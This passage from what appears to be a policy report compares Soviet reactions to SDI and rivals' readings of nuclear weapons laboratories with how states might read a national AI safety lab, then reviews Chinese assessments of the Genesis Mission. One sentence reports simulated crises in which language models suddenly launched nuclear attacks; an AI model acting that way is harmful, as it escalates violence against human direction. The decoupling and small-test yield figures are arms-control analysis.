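Other American programmes strengthened the suspicion. The United States was modernising its long-range nuclear forces and was about to deploy missiles in Europe that could, in theory, hit Soviet targets at very short notice. Soviet officials saw these programmes and SDI as a coordinated attempt to change the strategic balance. They also felt betrayed because they had accepted American arguments against missile defence when they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972.

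Some in the Soviet Union feared that the shield could also be used to attack. The historian Westwick (2008) argues in *The strategic offense initiative?* that scholars have paid too little attention to this fear. Soviet officials rarely used the programme's official name and instead called it "space-strike weapons", meaning weapons in orbit that could hit targets on the ground. A laser powerful enough to destroy a rising missile might also set fire to a city. Two American analysts, Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli, reached the same conclusion in 1985, when they calculated that a Soviet laser system built for missile defence could burn American cities in minutes each.

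In 1986 physicists from the US National Academy of Sciences briefed the State Department on the question. They judged such attacks technically feasible but much less effective than nuclear weapons, and concluded that American diplomats could credibly deny any offensive intent. Their conclusion assumed that Soviet analysts would also ask what made military sense. Gorbachev had already rejected that approach in a June 1985 letter to Reagan, writing that "any weapon system is evaluated by its capabilities" and that he would not rely on assurances of good intentions. Reagan replied that he agreed such matters could not be taken on faith, but also assured him that the United States had no intention of gaining an advantage.

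### Where Soviet officials disagreed

Soviet suspicion produced little activity at first. The Military Industrial Commission, which oversaw weapons projects, planned about 20 meetings for the third quarter of 1983, and Podvig could not link the subject of any of them to Reagan's initiative. Moscow did propose a treaty banning weapons in space that August, and stopped testing its anti-satellite weapons, but Podvig traces both steps to earlier Soviet efforts.

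The Soviet scientists who studied SDI doubted that it would work. A commission on beam weapons, chaired by the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, concluded that even prototypes were unlikely before about 2000. Velikhov also helped organise a public study by Soviet scientists, who worked closely with American colleagues. But these scientists still distrusted SDI's purpose. In a 1983 draft, the public group warned that a space-based system could serve as a direct weapon of attack and deliver a first strike.

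The design bureaus that built Soviet missiles and spacecraft had more to gain from taking the threat seriously. One of them, Energia, had already designed battle stations for orbit, and its parent ministry wanted a large programme to match the American one. Some senior officers also took the threat seriously. "With space-based weapons an attack could come in nanoseconds," said one general, who feared the General Staff would have no time to make decisions.

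Political leaders were caught between the two groups. In March 1986 Gorbachev asked his advisers, "Maybe we shouldn't be so afraid of SDI?", but added that they could not simply disregard it. Roald Sagdeev, who ran the Soviet space research institute, later said that the Americans had oversold SDI and the Russians had overbought it. They all argued much more about whether the shield would work and how to respond than about whether Reagan meant what he said.

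### What the Soviet Union approved

The design bureaus prevailed at first. On 15 July 1985 the party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers approved two large research and development programmes, D-20 for ground-based defences and SK-1000 for space-based defences and anti-satellite weapons. The programmes were meant to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the Soviet Union needed its own shield. The decision did not commit the government to deploying anything.

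Podvig's account of the individual projects shows that SDI started little of the work in SK-1000, though the programme looks like a Soviet attempt to match it. SK-1000 took in virtually every Soviet satellite and space launcher then under way, and even the Mir space station. Podvig thinks the industry probably bundled these projects together to get more reliable funding.

| Project | Began | What became of it |
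|---|---|---|
| A-135, missile defence for Moscow | Approved 1978 | Entered experimental service in 1989 |
| Skif, a laser in orbit for attacking satellites | 1976 | A test craft failed to reach orbit in May 1987, and work stopped by that September |
| Kontakt, an anti-satellite rocket carried by a fighter | November 1984, two weeks after an American test of a similar weapon | The interceptor never flew |
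| Naryad-V, an anti-satellite weapon launched from the ground | New in 1985 | One test of the interceptor, in 1990 |
| Albatros, a missile with a gliding warhead | February 1987 | The missile project ended in 1989, but the warhead flew in 1990 and again in 2004 |

SDI probably did speed up some of the older projects. The government ordered the Skif test craft to fly in 1986, earlier than planned, even though it would be little more than a mock-up. Research money also rose. The CIA had a report that funding for "space defense" research increased fivefold in 1984, while overall science funding stayed the same. One of its sources said in November 1985 that he was getting six times his 1984 budget for work related to SDI. But the agency knew of no major new procurement programme to copy or counter SDI.

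The Soviet government approved research on a defense of the Star Wars kind in July 1985 but said nothing of it in public. That December, Velikhov told reporters that the Soviet Union would not get involved in any such "adventures", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Promise Stiff Response to ‘Star Wars’*. An American who relied on Soviet statements would have missed the matching effort, and one who saw the full list of SK-1000 projects would have thought it far bigger than it was.

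### Countering instead of matching

A state can counter a rival's programme by making it useless, which can be much cheaper than matching it by building the same thing. Soviet advisers came to prefer countering, which the two-option formula in the previous section leaves out.

According to the CIA, Soviet studies begun shortly after Reagan's speech had found that countering SDI would be quicker, easier and less risky than building a similar system. Beam weapons depended on technologies that Soviet industry found difficult, and would compete for resources with Gorbachev's plans to modernise the economy. Countermeasures could mostly use proven technology. Engineers could shorten a missile's engine burn, when it was easiest to detect and hit, or spin the missile so that a laser could not heat one spot for long. They could add decoys, or fit a missile with several second stages so that the defence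 would face many targets much earlier in the flight. The Soviet Union could also attack the American satellites.

On 14 October 1986, two days after the summit in Reykjavik, the Politburo asked for proposals to speed up this work. In the summer of 1987 the government approved the two resulting programmes, one focused on getting missiles through a shield and the other on attacking satellites. Soviet planners estimated that the anti-satellite programme would cost about 5 per cent as much as D-20 and under 1 per cent as much as SK-1000. These comparisons exaggerate the saving, since SK-1000 included space launchers that the Soviet Union would have built anyway, but the gap is very large.

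American estimates gave the Soviet case less support, suggesting that countering the shield would be cheap only if the Soviet Union attacked satellites or modified missiles it already had. The CIA estimated that a few hundred anti-satellite interceptors would cost less than 10 billion roubles. Overwhelming the shield with extra missiles would cost 73 billion, about twice what the agency expected Moscow to spend on those missiles over ten years, and more than the roughly 50 billion needed for a ground-based defence of key targets across the Soviet Union.

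Plans for cheap countermeasures made it safer for Soviet leaders to agree to arms cuts. In late 1987 Gorbachev told Reagan in Washington that he thought SDI was a waste of money and would not work, but "if that's what you want to do, go ahead". Podvig dates the Soviet retreat to that year and gives much of the credit to the countermeasure plans. Westwick finds that Moscow kept tying SDI to the talks on long-range weapons until 1989, partly because it still feared attacks from space on ground targets, which decoys would not help against. By 1989 the Americans were also losing interest in beam weapons and turning to small rocket interceptors, which could not attack the ground.

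### An offer to share the shield

Reagan's answer to the fear of a first strike was to give the Soviet Union the shield too. At Reykjavik in October 1986, he and Gorbachev came close to agreeing to eliminate their nuclear weapons over ten years. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), the American record of their last session, has Reagan saying of the defences, "We will make it available to the Soviet side if it wants it."

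Gorbachev did not believe Reagan's promise to share the technology. The National Security Archive (2006), a research group that has published both sides' records of the summit, reports that he answered that the United States would not even share milking machines. The Los Angeles Times' *Reagan’s Parting Shot* repeats another newspaper's version, in which he complained that Washington did not share its oil and gas technology. Either way, he was judging the promise by how the United States already behaved. The CIA soon counted American export controls among the obstacles to Soviet work on SDI, which supported his view.

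Reagan's offer to share the shield was not a credible signal of peaceful intent because he gave up nothing by making it. He had no shield to hand over and did not expect to deploy one for about ten years, by which time he would be out of office. A president who wanted the shield for a first strike could have made the same promise. Georgy Arbatov, an adviser in the Soviet delegation, told the Americans that their position required "an exceptional level of trust".

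The National Security Archive suggests that if Gorbachev had simply accepted Reagan's offer to share the technology, Washington would have been under pressure to deliver, probably against fierce opposition from its own armed forces and foreign-policy officials. Gorbachev could have learned something from how the Americans responded. A government that doubts a safety lab's offer of access could test it the same way, by accepting and asking for a date.

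Gorbachev asked for a larger American concession, that both sides confine tests of space-based defences to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan replied that researchers eventually have to test outdoors, and that he had promised Americans not to give up SDI. He couldn't see why anyone would fear a missile defence once the missiles were gone. Gorbachev was worried about the years before then, when each cut would make even a weak shield more useful to an attacker. He said people in Moscow would call him a fool if he accepted testing outside the laboratory.

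Reagan's refusal ended the summit, but it was poor evidence of hostile intent, because he would have refused to stop testing the shield whether he sincerely believed in it or was planning a first strike. By 30 October the Politburo was discussing whether to allow tests in the air and on ground ranges, though still not in space. Reagan's own staff did not regard SDI as purely protective. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* includes talking points from 14 October in which National Security Council staff treated the programme as leverage over Moscow.

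### Did SDI set off a build-up?

Some Americans credit SDI with helping to end the Cold War by confronting the Soviet Union with a technological race it could not win. Gerold Yonas, the programme's first chief scientist, always felt that it played some part, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. But SDI could have exhausted the Soviet economy only if Moscow had spent heavily in response.

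The CIA in 1987 and Podvig thirty years later used largely different sources, and neither found a large new Soviet weapons programme in response to SDI. Podvig concludes that the Soviet response put no measurable stress on the economy, because the expensive projects predated SDI and most of the others never got beyond paper. He admits that Soviet cost figures are very unreliable, so he relies mainly on what the Soviet Union tested and deployed.

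In February 1987 Kenneth Adelman, the head of the US arms control agency, said that Moscow had spent $150 billion on missile defence and had started long before SDI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Puts Soviet ‘Star Wars’ Cost at $150 Billion*. He was arguing that Soviet complaints about SDI were hypocritical, and his total was a US government estimate of an adversary's spending. But if he was right about the dates, SDI cannot have caused most of the spending.

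SDI did have some effect. Podvig argues that it strengthened the people in Moscow who benefited from an arms race, and that opponents of the 1985 programmes had no alternative to offer until arms talks revived. Weapons designed to defeat SDI also outlasted it. Russia tested one of them, the Albatros gliding warhead, again in 2004, long after the United States had abandoned SDI, and presented it as an answer to newer American defences.

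Moscow might not have kept its response small. The CIA expected Soviet planners to make the important decisions between 1988 and 1990, while they prepared the five-year plan for 1991 to 1995. By then the two governments were negotiating arms cuts and the American commitment to SDI was shrinking, and in 1991 the Soviet Union broke up. Podvig himself thinks that a new round of the arms race would have followed if the arms talks had failed. The Soviet Union was suspicious of SDI but limited itself to research while it waited to see whether the threat was real.

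### Why a training run leaves less time

The Soviet Union could wait to respond because the shield was years away. Its leaders apparently assumed that they could put off major weapons programmes until at least the early 1990s. The United States would have had to test a beam weapon and launch it into orbit before it threatened anyone, and Soviet observers could have watched much of this. A safety lab, by contrast, could pass its model's weights to a military agency on the day the training run ended.

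Gorbachev's proposal at Reykjavik would also be hard to apply to AI. He could accept ten years of laboratory research on SDI because a laser in a laboratory cannot shoot down a missile. An army, however, would use the same AI model that safety researchers study in the laboratory. To get a similar delay, a rival would have to ask for limits on the training run or control over who may use the weights.

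In one respect, a training run should alarm a rival less than SDI did. SDI was meant to stop the missiles the Soviet Union relied on to deter a nuclear attack, whereas a new AI model does not by itself disable anyone's missiles.

A rival that was alarmed, however, might find the model harder to counter than SDI. Soviet engineers planned their countermeasures with detailed knowledge of what SDI was expected to do, and scientists in both countries had discussed the technology openly. A foreign government would know much less about work done at Hammond's top-secret sites. It could strengthen its computer networks against a model that finds software flaws, but it would not know which flaws the model had found.

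## How nuclear rivals read weapons laboratories with a safety mandate

The American nuclear weapons laboratories are a closer parallel to a safety lab than SDI, which was meant to produce a new kind of defence. A safety lab would study dangerous devices of a kind its country already has. Since 1992 the weapons laboratories have had to keep existing warheads safe and reliable without exploding any, and their directors argue that this takes some of the most advanced scientific equipment in the world.

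### What replaced the explosions

The United States conducted the last of its 1,054 nuclear tests in 1992. In August 1995 President Clinton supported a complete ban on testing. He said the laboratories' directors had assured him they could maintain the arsenal through "Science Based Stockpile Stewardship", but he could not dismiss the possibility that the programme would fall short, according to his statement in the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Energy's Inertial Confinement Fusion Program* (1997). The laboratories therefore also kept up their testing skills, partly through plutonium experiments in Nevada, according to Physics Today's *The big science of stockpile stewardship*.

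The plutonium and chemical explosives in warheads change over the decades, and engineers sometimes have to replace old parts. The laboratories must judge whether an old or altered warhead would still work and whether it could go off by accident.

Supercomputers simulate the explosion using codes that rely on data from past tests. These codes can predict how a warhead would behave after forty years in storage. They can also predict how a warhead that nobody has built would behave, though with less confidence the more it differs from the designs the laboratories have tested.

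In subcritical experiments, scientists use chemical explosives to compress small amounts of plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction, in which each split atom causes at least one more to split. They do this in tunnels at the old Nevada test site, which NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) describes from a 2024 visit. The results show how plutonium behaves under great pressure, which both maintenance engineers and weapon designers need to know.

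The National Ignition Facility in California, which cost $3.5 billion, fires 192 laser beams at a capsule of hydrogen to make its atoms fuse. In Scripps News' *How a lab in California*, the physicist Mark Herrmann said the facility's purpose was to "recreate the environments that are found in operating nuclear weapons". Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which runs it, says scientists can use it to study one part of a weapon's physics at a time and to check their simulation codes. The laboratory has used the results to help refurbish the W80-4 warhead. Refurbishment is maintenance, but the W80-4 is intended for a new cruise missile, so an analyst in Moscow would see an old warhead becoming part of a more modern force.

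American officials have sometimes made the programme sound more threatening than it may be. For the programme's twentieth anniversary, the Department of Energy (2015) claimed that stewardship had provided more detailed knowledge than explosive testing could have. Americans could take this to mean that the country was safe without tests, while foreign readers could conclude that the United States had given up very little by stopping them.

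### India's objection

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, negotiated in Geneva from 1994 to 1996, prohibits every nuclear explosion, however small, but allows computer simulation, subcritical experiments and laser fusion. India objected that this let the nuclear powers keep improving their weapons in laboratories.

India proposed a test ban in 1954, as its representative reminded reporters at the United Nations (1996). In early 1996 its delegation submitted papers calling for explicit language against qualitative improvements in weapons, according to the Acronym Institute. India also wanted to delete the word "explosion" from the treaty's wording, which would have extended the ban to laboratory tests and computer simulation. Outlook India's *The scope of CTBT* sets out the argument. Arundhati Ghose, India's ambassador, said that the draft was only a "nuclear weapon test explosion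 ban treaty".

By August India's case was more specific. It told the conference that subcritical testing, advanced simulation and the weapons uses of laser ignition would lead to "fourth generation nuclear weapons", according to the United Nations' record of 20 August 1996. The term loosely covers designs more advanced than the hydrogen bomb. India could make this case without claiming that Clinton was lying about maintenance, because its objection was that the laboratories would gain the ability to design new weapons, whatever he intended. Gorbachev had made much the same argument about SDI.

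Thirty years later, no state is known to have fielded a fourth-generation weapon. India was right that the laboratories' tools could help weapons designers, but it seems to have overestimated what they could develop without test explosions.

India also had its own reasons to oppose the treaty. NIAS's *India and the CTBT negotiations*, a first-person account from the talks, says that India had clearly already decided to build nuclear weapons. The treaty would have stopped India from testing them, leaving it with data from a single explosion in 1974 while the United States had data from more than a thousand. India refused to sign, and tested weapons in 1998. Its complaint about the laboratories was accurate on the physics, but it is weak evidence that fear of the laboratories changed what India did.

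### What Russia and China have objected to

Russia and China were much closer to the American position in 1996. Along with Britain, France and the United States, they repeatedly rejected India's demand for a deadline for nuclear disarmament, according to Outlook India. Both signed the treaty, which permitted laboratory work. As nuclear powers, they would need laboratories if they gave up test explosions.

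Russia and China have recently voiced public concern that the United States might resume explosive nuclear testing. Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in November 2023 but promised not to test as long as Washington didn't. *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026) reports that Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy to the International Atomic Energy Agency, repeated this position in November 2026. He said that if any state tested, Russia would have to take "adequate and proportional" countermeasures. China has urged the United States to renew its commitment to the testing moratorium.

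Moscow and Beijing can tolerate the American weapons laboratories partly because they know that a departure from the laboratory programme would involve an underground nuclear explosion. That would be a distinct event, and they could base their policy on whether it happened.

### American accusations of very small tests

Washington has found it harder to trust Russia and China. In May 2019 Robert Ashley, the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, said that Russia was probably not observing the testing moratorium to the American "zero-yield" standard, which forbids even the smallest self-sustaining reaction. That August the State Department reported that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018", but it did not allege a violation.

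The accusation against China became direct on 6 February 2026. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's undersecretary for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted an explosive test on 22 June 2020 and had tried to hide it. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first direct American charge that China had broken its obligations as a signatory. DiNanno also said that China had prepared tests with yields equivalent to hundreds of tons of TNT. (The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15,000.)

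The public evidence is a magnitude 2.75 tremor recorded at a seismic station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from Lop Nur, China's old test site. Christopher Yeaw, another State Department official, said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. The organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring network found two very small events twelve seconds apart and said it could not determine their cause from the data. Ben Dando, who leads seismology and verification at the Norwegian monitoring body NORSAR, told NPR that the wave pattern was consistent with an explosion, but that the signal was weak and came from only one station, so the event could have been natural.

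Satellite images haven't settled whether China set off an underground nuclear blast. According to IBTimes UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, found nothing conclusive and noted that a test could have taken place outside the area it examined. Analysts have seen new drilling and at least one new tunnel at Lop Nur, but a state preparing subcritical experiments would also dig tunnels.

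China called the charge "completely groundless" and accused Washington of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. China had some reason to suspect this. In October 2025 President Trump had said that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned this announcement just before he raised the alleged Chinese tests.

So each government could explain the other's conduct as preparation for testing, but they kept talking. Lianhe Zaobao's *中美据报私下探讨核武问题*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report of September 2026, describes private meetings in Geneva, New York and Morocco. American officials had begun to stress new checks, and experts had suggested putting seismic instruments in or near test sites and radiation detectors inside them. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council, all nuclear powers that signed the treaty, might adopt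 the checks together so that China would not be singled out. Jonathan Czin, a former White House official who worked on China, said in the same report that Beijing regards arms-control talks with Washington as a trap.

On 30 September the US Energy Department announced that it had detonated chemical explosives underground, and said the aim was to get better at detecting low-yield nuclear explosions, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). A month earlier, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, had warned that any return to nuclear testing could set off "reciprocal tests and an arms race" (Lederer, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026).

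In October CNN's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* reported informal talks about letting each side visit the other's weapons laboratories, and perhaps its test sites. One source said the Chinese had raised the idea first. China's foreign ministry then denied discussing any such exchange, according to *Эксперт оценил планы США и Китая по взаимным визитам на ядерные объекты*, from the Russian state outlet Vesti.ru. On 19 November the Chinese, Russian and American presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint text, carried in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention testing. The dispute over the 2020 event has therefore not changed since February, although the American and Chinese governments have reportedly discussed ways to avoid another one.

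### The laser at Mianyang

American analysts have also been in India's position, judging another state's laboratory from outside. In January 2025 Reuters reported that China appeared to be building a very large laser-fusion centre at Mianyang, in Sichuan province. Decker Eveleth, a researcher at the American research organisation CNA, found it in satellite photographs. Four long arms would hold the lasers, around a central bay that he estimated to be about 50 per cent larger than the one at the National Ignition Facility. Construction documents called it the Laser Fusion Major Device Laboratory (Doyle, *Satellite images show China building huge secret fusion research facility, analysts say*).

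William Alberque of the Stimson Centre, an American think tank, told Reuters that any country with such a laser facility "can and probably will be" improving its weapon designs. That includes the United States, whose officials describe their own laser as a tool for maintaining old warheads. India reached the same conclusion about the American laboratories in 1996.

Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, was less worried. He said laser and subcritical experiments are crucial to the American arsenal because scientists can compare the results with a large stock of test data. China has exploded only 45 devices, so he thought the centre would not make "an enormous difference". By the same argument, a rival who sees only a foreign safety lab's equipment may overestimate what its researchers can do with it if they lack the data or experience to use it well.

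In Paddison's *China is building a giant laser*, Eveleth says that the laser centre could reassure other countries that China isn't planning explosive tests, because a state that meant to test would have less need for an expensive substitute. He adds that the laser could also help China design smaller and more sophisticated weapons. Both may be true, and the photographs can't show which purpose matters more to Beijing.

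Others saw the building as part of a race for clean energy. Andrew Holland, who leads the Fusion Industry Association, told CNN that China would win unless the United States and its allies invested. A frontier safety lab could likewise lead a rival country's AI companies to call for their own side to speed up, even if that country's generals were unconcerned.

China did little to help foreign analysts choose between interpretations. Its foreign ministry referred Reuters to the "competent authority", and its science ministry didn't reply. The United States has told foreigners far more about its own laboratories, including the amount of laser energy and the warheads that benefit. These disclosures haven't removed the suspicion of design work, but they have allowed people to discuss it in detail.

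### Did rivals copy the American programme?

Russia, Britain and France also operate laser-fusion facilities for research of this kind. All these states probably built them because they had stopped exploding weapons but wanted to keep them, and so needed another way to check that the weapons worked. Rivalry with the United States is less likely to be the main reason, because Britain and France are its two closest nuclear allies.

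The similar designs don't show much either. Omar Hurricane, the chief fusion scientist at Livermore, told Reuters that the size of such a facility reflects the power designers think they need to ignite the fuel. China could have copied the layout because the Americans had shown that it worked, without fearing American intentions.

In December 2022, the American laser first released more fusion energy than its beams delivered. That success cannot have prompted China to start the Mianyang project, because an American official had published pictures of the cleared site in November 2020. It may have sped up construction, which accelerated after China lifted its Covid restrictions at about the same time, but the end of the restrictions would explain the acceleration just as well.

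Historians could separate SDI's effects from older Soviet plans because they had a Soviet official's papers. Nobody outside China has published comparable papers about Mianyang. Prestige, energy research, the test ban and a wish to keep up with the Americans could all have contributed, and the public record gives little basis for weighing them. However, nothing in it shows a government founding a weapons laboratory because it mistook American maintenance for a secret build-up.

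Reactions are easier to trace when governments talk about nuclear explosions. Russia has said it would respond to an American test, and Trump has cited what he says Russia and China are doing to justify an American return to testing. So the strongest pressure to match a rival comes from a suspected breach of the test ban, even one that might have had little military value.

### A limit that outsiders can check

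The ban helped to contain suspicion because distant instruments can often distinguish the activities it prohibits from those it allows. The treaty's network has more than 300 monitoring stations and can detect explosions of about 500 tons or more anywhere in the world. Two Livermore experts cited by Liang estimate that it might detect explosions of a few tons or less at known test sites, where seismologists can compare new signals with records of old explosions.

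A state could try to muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which is called decoupling. The best recorded result, in a salt dome, reduced the apparent yield by a factor of 70. At that factor, a 400-ton explosion would look like one of about 6 tons. In hard rock, such as the granite at Lop Nur, the US National Academy of Sciences expected a factor of only 20 to 40, so the same explosion would look like 10 to 20 tons.

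The academy also asked what a state that cheated could learn from tests too small to be noticed. Liang's summary of its answers suggests that the tests hardest to detect would teach it the least.

| Yield | What a tester could gain |
|---|---|
| Barely above a self-sustaining reaction | Safety tests, some checks on simulation codes, some simple fission designs |
| Under 100 tons | Safety tests and simple low-yield fission weapons |
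| 100 to 1,000 tons | Better implosion designs and proof tests of compact weapons |

The treaty bans nuclear explosions of any yield, but instruments cannot reliably detect the smallest ones. VCDNP (2026), a disarmament research centre in Vienna, explains that "hydronuclear" experiments, which briefly start a self-sustaining reaction and release a little energy, break the ban. From outside, they would be very hard to tell from permitted subcritical experiments. The American accusations concern this range of yields and the slightly larger explosions that decoupling might hide. On-site inspections could help, but the treaty provides for them only once it enters into force, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

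### Whether AI training has a comparable line

The obvious limit for countries to agree on would be the size of a training run, and Biden's executive order on AI already used a threshold of 10^26 operations. A large run takes weeks or months, so inspectors could arrive while it was still going on, whereas seismologists can detect a nuclear test only after the explosion.

In other respects the limit would be much harder to check. Seismometers can detect a nuclear explosion from hundreds of miles away without the tester's consent, but a training run's heat and power use look the same as those of chips serving ordinary customers. An AI inspector would probably need records from inside the data centre or monitoring devices on its chips, and the state that owned them would have to agree. The United States has been discussing roughly similar arrangements for test sites with China, after thirty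 years of experience with a treaty.

Negotiators would also have to lower the computing limit regularly as algorithms improved, and each revision would give the state that was ahead a chance to argue for keeping the existing limit. A limit on explosive yield does not need such revisions, because a 500-ton explosion releases as much energy now as it did in 1996.

Cheating that is too small to detect could also matter much more in AI than in nuclear testing. A state that hides a tiny nuclear explosion learns a little about simple weapons, but the step that worries rivals most is large and visible. In AI, the dangerous step could be the later fine-tuning of a model for military use, which satellites would probably miss.

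The larger difficulty is what the safety lab wants to do. Stewardship reassured rivals, as far as it did, because the laboratories accepted a ban on the most alarming activity and studied warheads by other means. Hammond's lab would ask for permission to carry out the most alarming activity, on the grounds that nothing else would teach its researchers enough. In nuclear terms it resembles a laboratory that says it must keep exploding new weapons to make them safe. (Laboratories did once make a version of this argument, and some of the smallest tests in the table above were safety tests.)

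A state could instead found an AI lab modeled on stockpile stewardship. Its researchers would study models that companies had already trained, examine their internal workings and experiment on small models built to misbehave, while the government accepted a limit on new training runs. Clinton could support a test ban because the directors of his weapons laboratories told him they could maintain the arsenal without nuclear tests. AI researchers would have to be able to say that they could do their work without training larger models, and they disagree about whether they can. The weapons scientists also had data from 1,054 tests of the devices they were maintaining, whereas AI researchers have no data from the more powerful models they most want to understand.

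## How Chinese analysts read the Genesis Mission and the Super Intelligence Force

Chinese military academics and university researchers have been writing about AGI and American state AI programmes since early 2025. Their writings are more direct evidence than Star Wars and the weapons laboratories, which are only analogies for AI. None of the American programmes is a safety lab, and the largest, the Genesis Mission, openly aims at American leadership, so the writings can't show whether Chinese experts would believe a safety charter. They do show how Chinese experts see an American programme they consider competitive, and the public record gives some idea of whether the Chinese state responded.

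### An advisory commission and a military essay

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" that would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission cannot start a programme itself, but the comparison caught on in Washington. Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that Energy Secretary Chris Wright was calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" by February 2025.

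On 21 January 2025 *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of China's armed forces, printed a full-page essay, *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025). An English translation has since appeared on LessWrong. Rong and Hu both work at the National Defense University, which trains China's most senior commanders. Hu Xiaofeng was a major general and the chief designer of the army's first large computer war-gaming system.

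Rong and Hu think AGI would go well beyond improving existing weapons and accelerate science and technology in general. Swarms of autonomous weapons under its control would be strong in attack and hard to stop. The best defence might then be to strike first, which would create "new security dilemmas" and make war more likely. This would fall in the more dangerous column of Jervis's table, where attack has the advantage.

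Rong and Hu also worry about AGI itself. Some scholars hope it will prevent wars by giving leaders better intelligence, since many wars begin with a misjudgement. Rong and Hu answer that AGI is opaque and that nobody has used it in war. Commanders might trust it too much, and a state could easily overestimate what its adversary's AGI can do. A state must also choose between letting AGI fire weapons, which means a machine decides who lives and dies, and giving up much of the deterrent effect. The essay cites simulated crises in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks. Rong and Hu want AI to stay under human control, and they end by asking how to guard against "an adversary's AGI surprise strike".

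Chinese leaders who accepted all of this might not be quicker to accelerate. In the earlier formula, fear of a surprise strike raises *L*, the loss from leaving a hostile programme unanswered, but fear of losing control raises *S*, the danger of provoking an honest rival. If *L* rose from 10 to 20 and *S* from 6 to 12, the threshold for accelerating would fall only from 0.44 to 0.41.

The essay is weak evidence of Chinese policy. It was not a dissenting view, because editors at *PLA Daily* check articles against the positions of the army and the Communist Party. But it appeared on page 7, in a discussion column that had already run for more than 70 instalments, and the translator found no visible follow-up. Later military writing turned to practical matters such as procurement and using models from DeepSeek. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives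 on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 Chinese journals and newspapers and found that the military was mainly concerned with building AI into its existing operations, sharing data between its branches and improving logistics.

There is also little reason to treat the essay as a reaction to the American commission, since Rong and Hu don't mention its recommendation or say which country the adversary is. They are unusually clear that they mean AGI, because they use the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, once and then switch to the English abbreviation. The Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, which confuses foreign readers of many official documents.

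### What Trump ordered in November 2025

President Trump signed the order creating the Genesis Mission, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), on 24 November 2025. In it he writes that America is "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI. He asks for an effort comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, which he describes as a critical basis for the Department of Energy and its national laboratories.

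The order requires the department to build the American Science and Security Platform, which would join the laboratories' supercomputers to scientific data that the federal government has collected over decades. Researchers would use it to train models for particular sciences and to create AI agents that test hypotheses, some in robotic laboratories. The priorities are advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information and semiconductors. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 problems for the platform to address, and 270 days to try to show that it worked on one of them.

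Trump expects Genesis to strengthen national security, one of its several declared purposes, and he includes "national security sites" among the resources to be combined. Classification rules apply, and the department must vet outside users to the highest standards. The order doesn't give the platform any task in weapons design or AI safety, and it doesn't mention AGI or name any rival state.

The most important difference between Genesis and Hammond's lab is therefore that Trump did not order a frontier training run. The platform is supposed to support large-scale training, but of models for science. Genesis also lacked the means of the Manhattan Project. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) point out in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* that an executive order can assign responsibilities but cannot supply new money or legal authority. Foreign analysts had to decide whether to give more weight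 to the atomic bomb comparison or to the lack of new money.

### Aimed at China, but how strong?

Li Yan, who directs research on technology and cyber security at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank in Beijing, published the assessment *America's Genesis Mission* sixteen days later. Li (2025) considers the order "clearly aimed at challenges from China", although the order names no country. In Li's account, Washington has realised that chip embargoes and spending by its biggest technology companies will not keep it ahead, and it is turning to AI for science to fill the gap.

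Li also writes that Trump acknowledges in his order that American science lags behind China's, but the published text contains no such admission. Li may have had another White House document in mind, or may have read into the order what a worried rival ought to say. Li's broader inference was sound, though. *The Genesis Mission*, from the American think tank CSIS, likewise describes the administration as trying to restore America's technological lead over China.

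Li concluded that China was the target but was not especially alarmed. Li thinks the Manhattan label is "little more than a political rallying point". The Manhattan Project was a secret wartime effort to solve a defined set of physics and engineering problems. AI progresses through constant changes in data, algorithms and computing power, while talent and technology cross borders, and Li doubts that a central platform can direct it. Trump had also cut federal research funding and had limited time left in office, and some American regions were already short of electricity. Government agencies, universities and companies would have to share valuable data with one another.

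Soviet scientists similarly distrusted the purpose of Star Wars but doubted that it would work. Jervis argued that governments tend to see a rival as more united than it is. Li's essay is a small counterexample, because Li expects the US government to struggle to get its own departments to cooperate.

A group at Fudan University in Shanghai takes the American comparison more seriously than Li, who sees a slogan. Xin, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *National Mobilization for the AI Era*, call Genesis a "nationwide mobilization comparable to the Apollo Program and the Manhattan Project". They see urgency and strategic ambition in it. They think Washington is using national power to join data, computing, talent and institutions into a single research system, and expect this to reshape technological competition.

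The two assessments may differ partly because of their readers. Li wrote in English for the website China-US Focus, where a calm Chinese expert could discourage American talk of a race. The Fudan group first published in Chinese. Chinese researchers who want more money for AI have some reason to stress American resolve, as the Soviet design bureaus did in the 1980s. This is only a guess about motives, and both assessments could be sincere.

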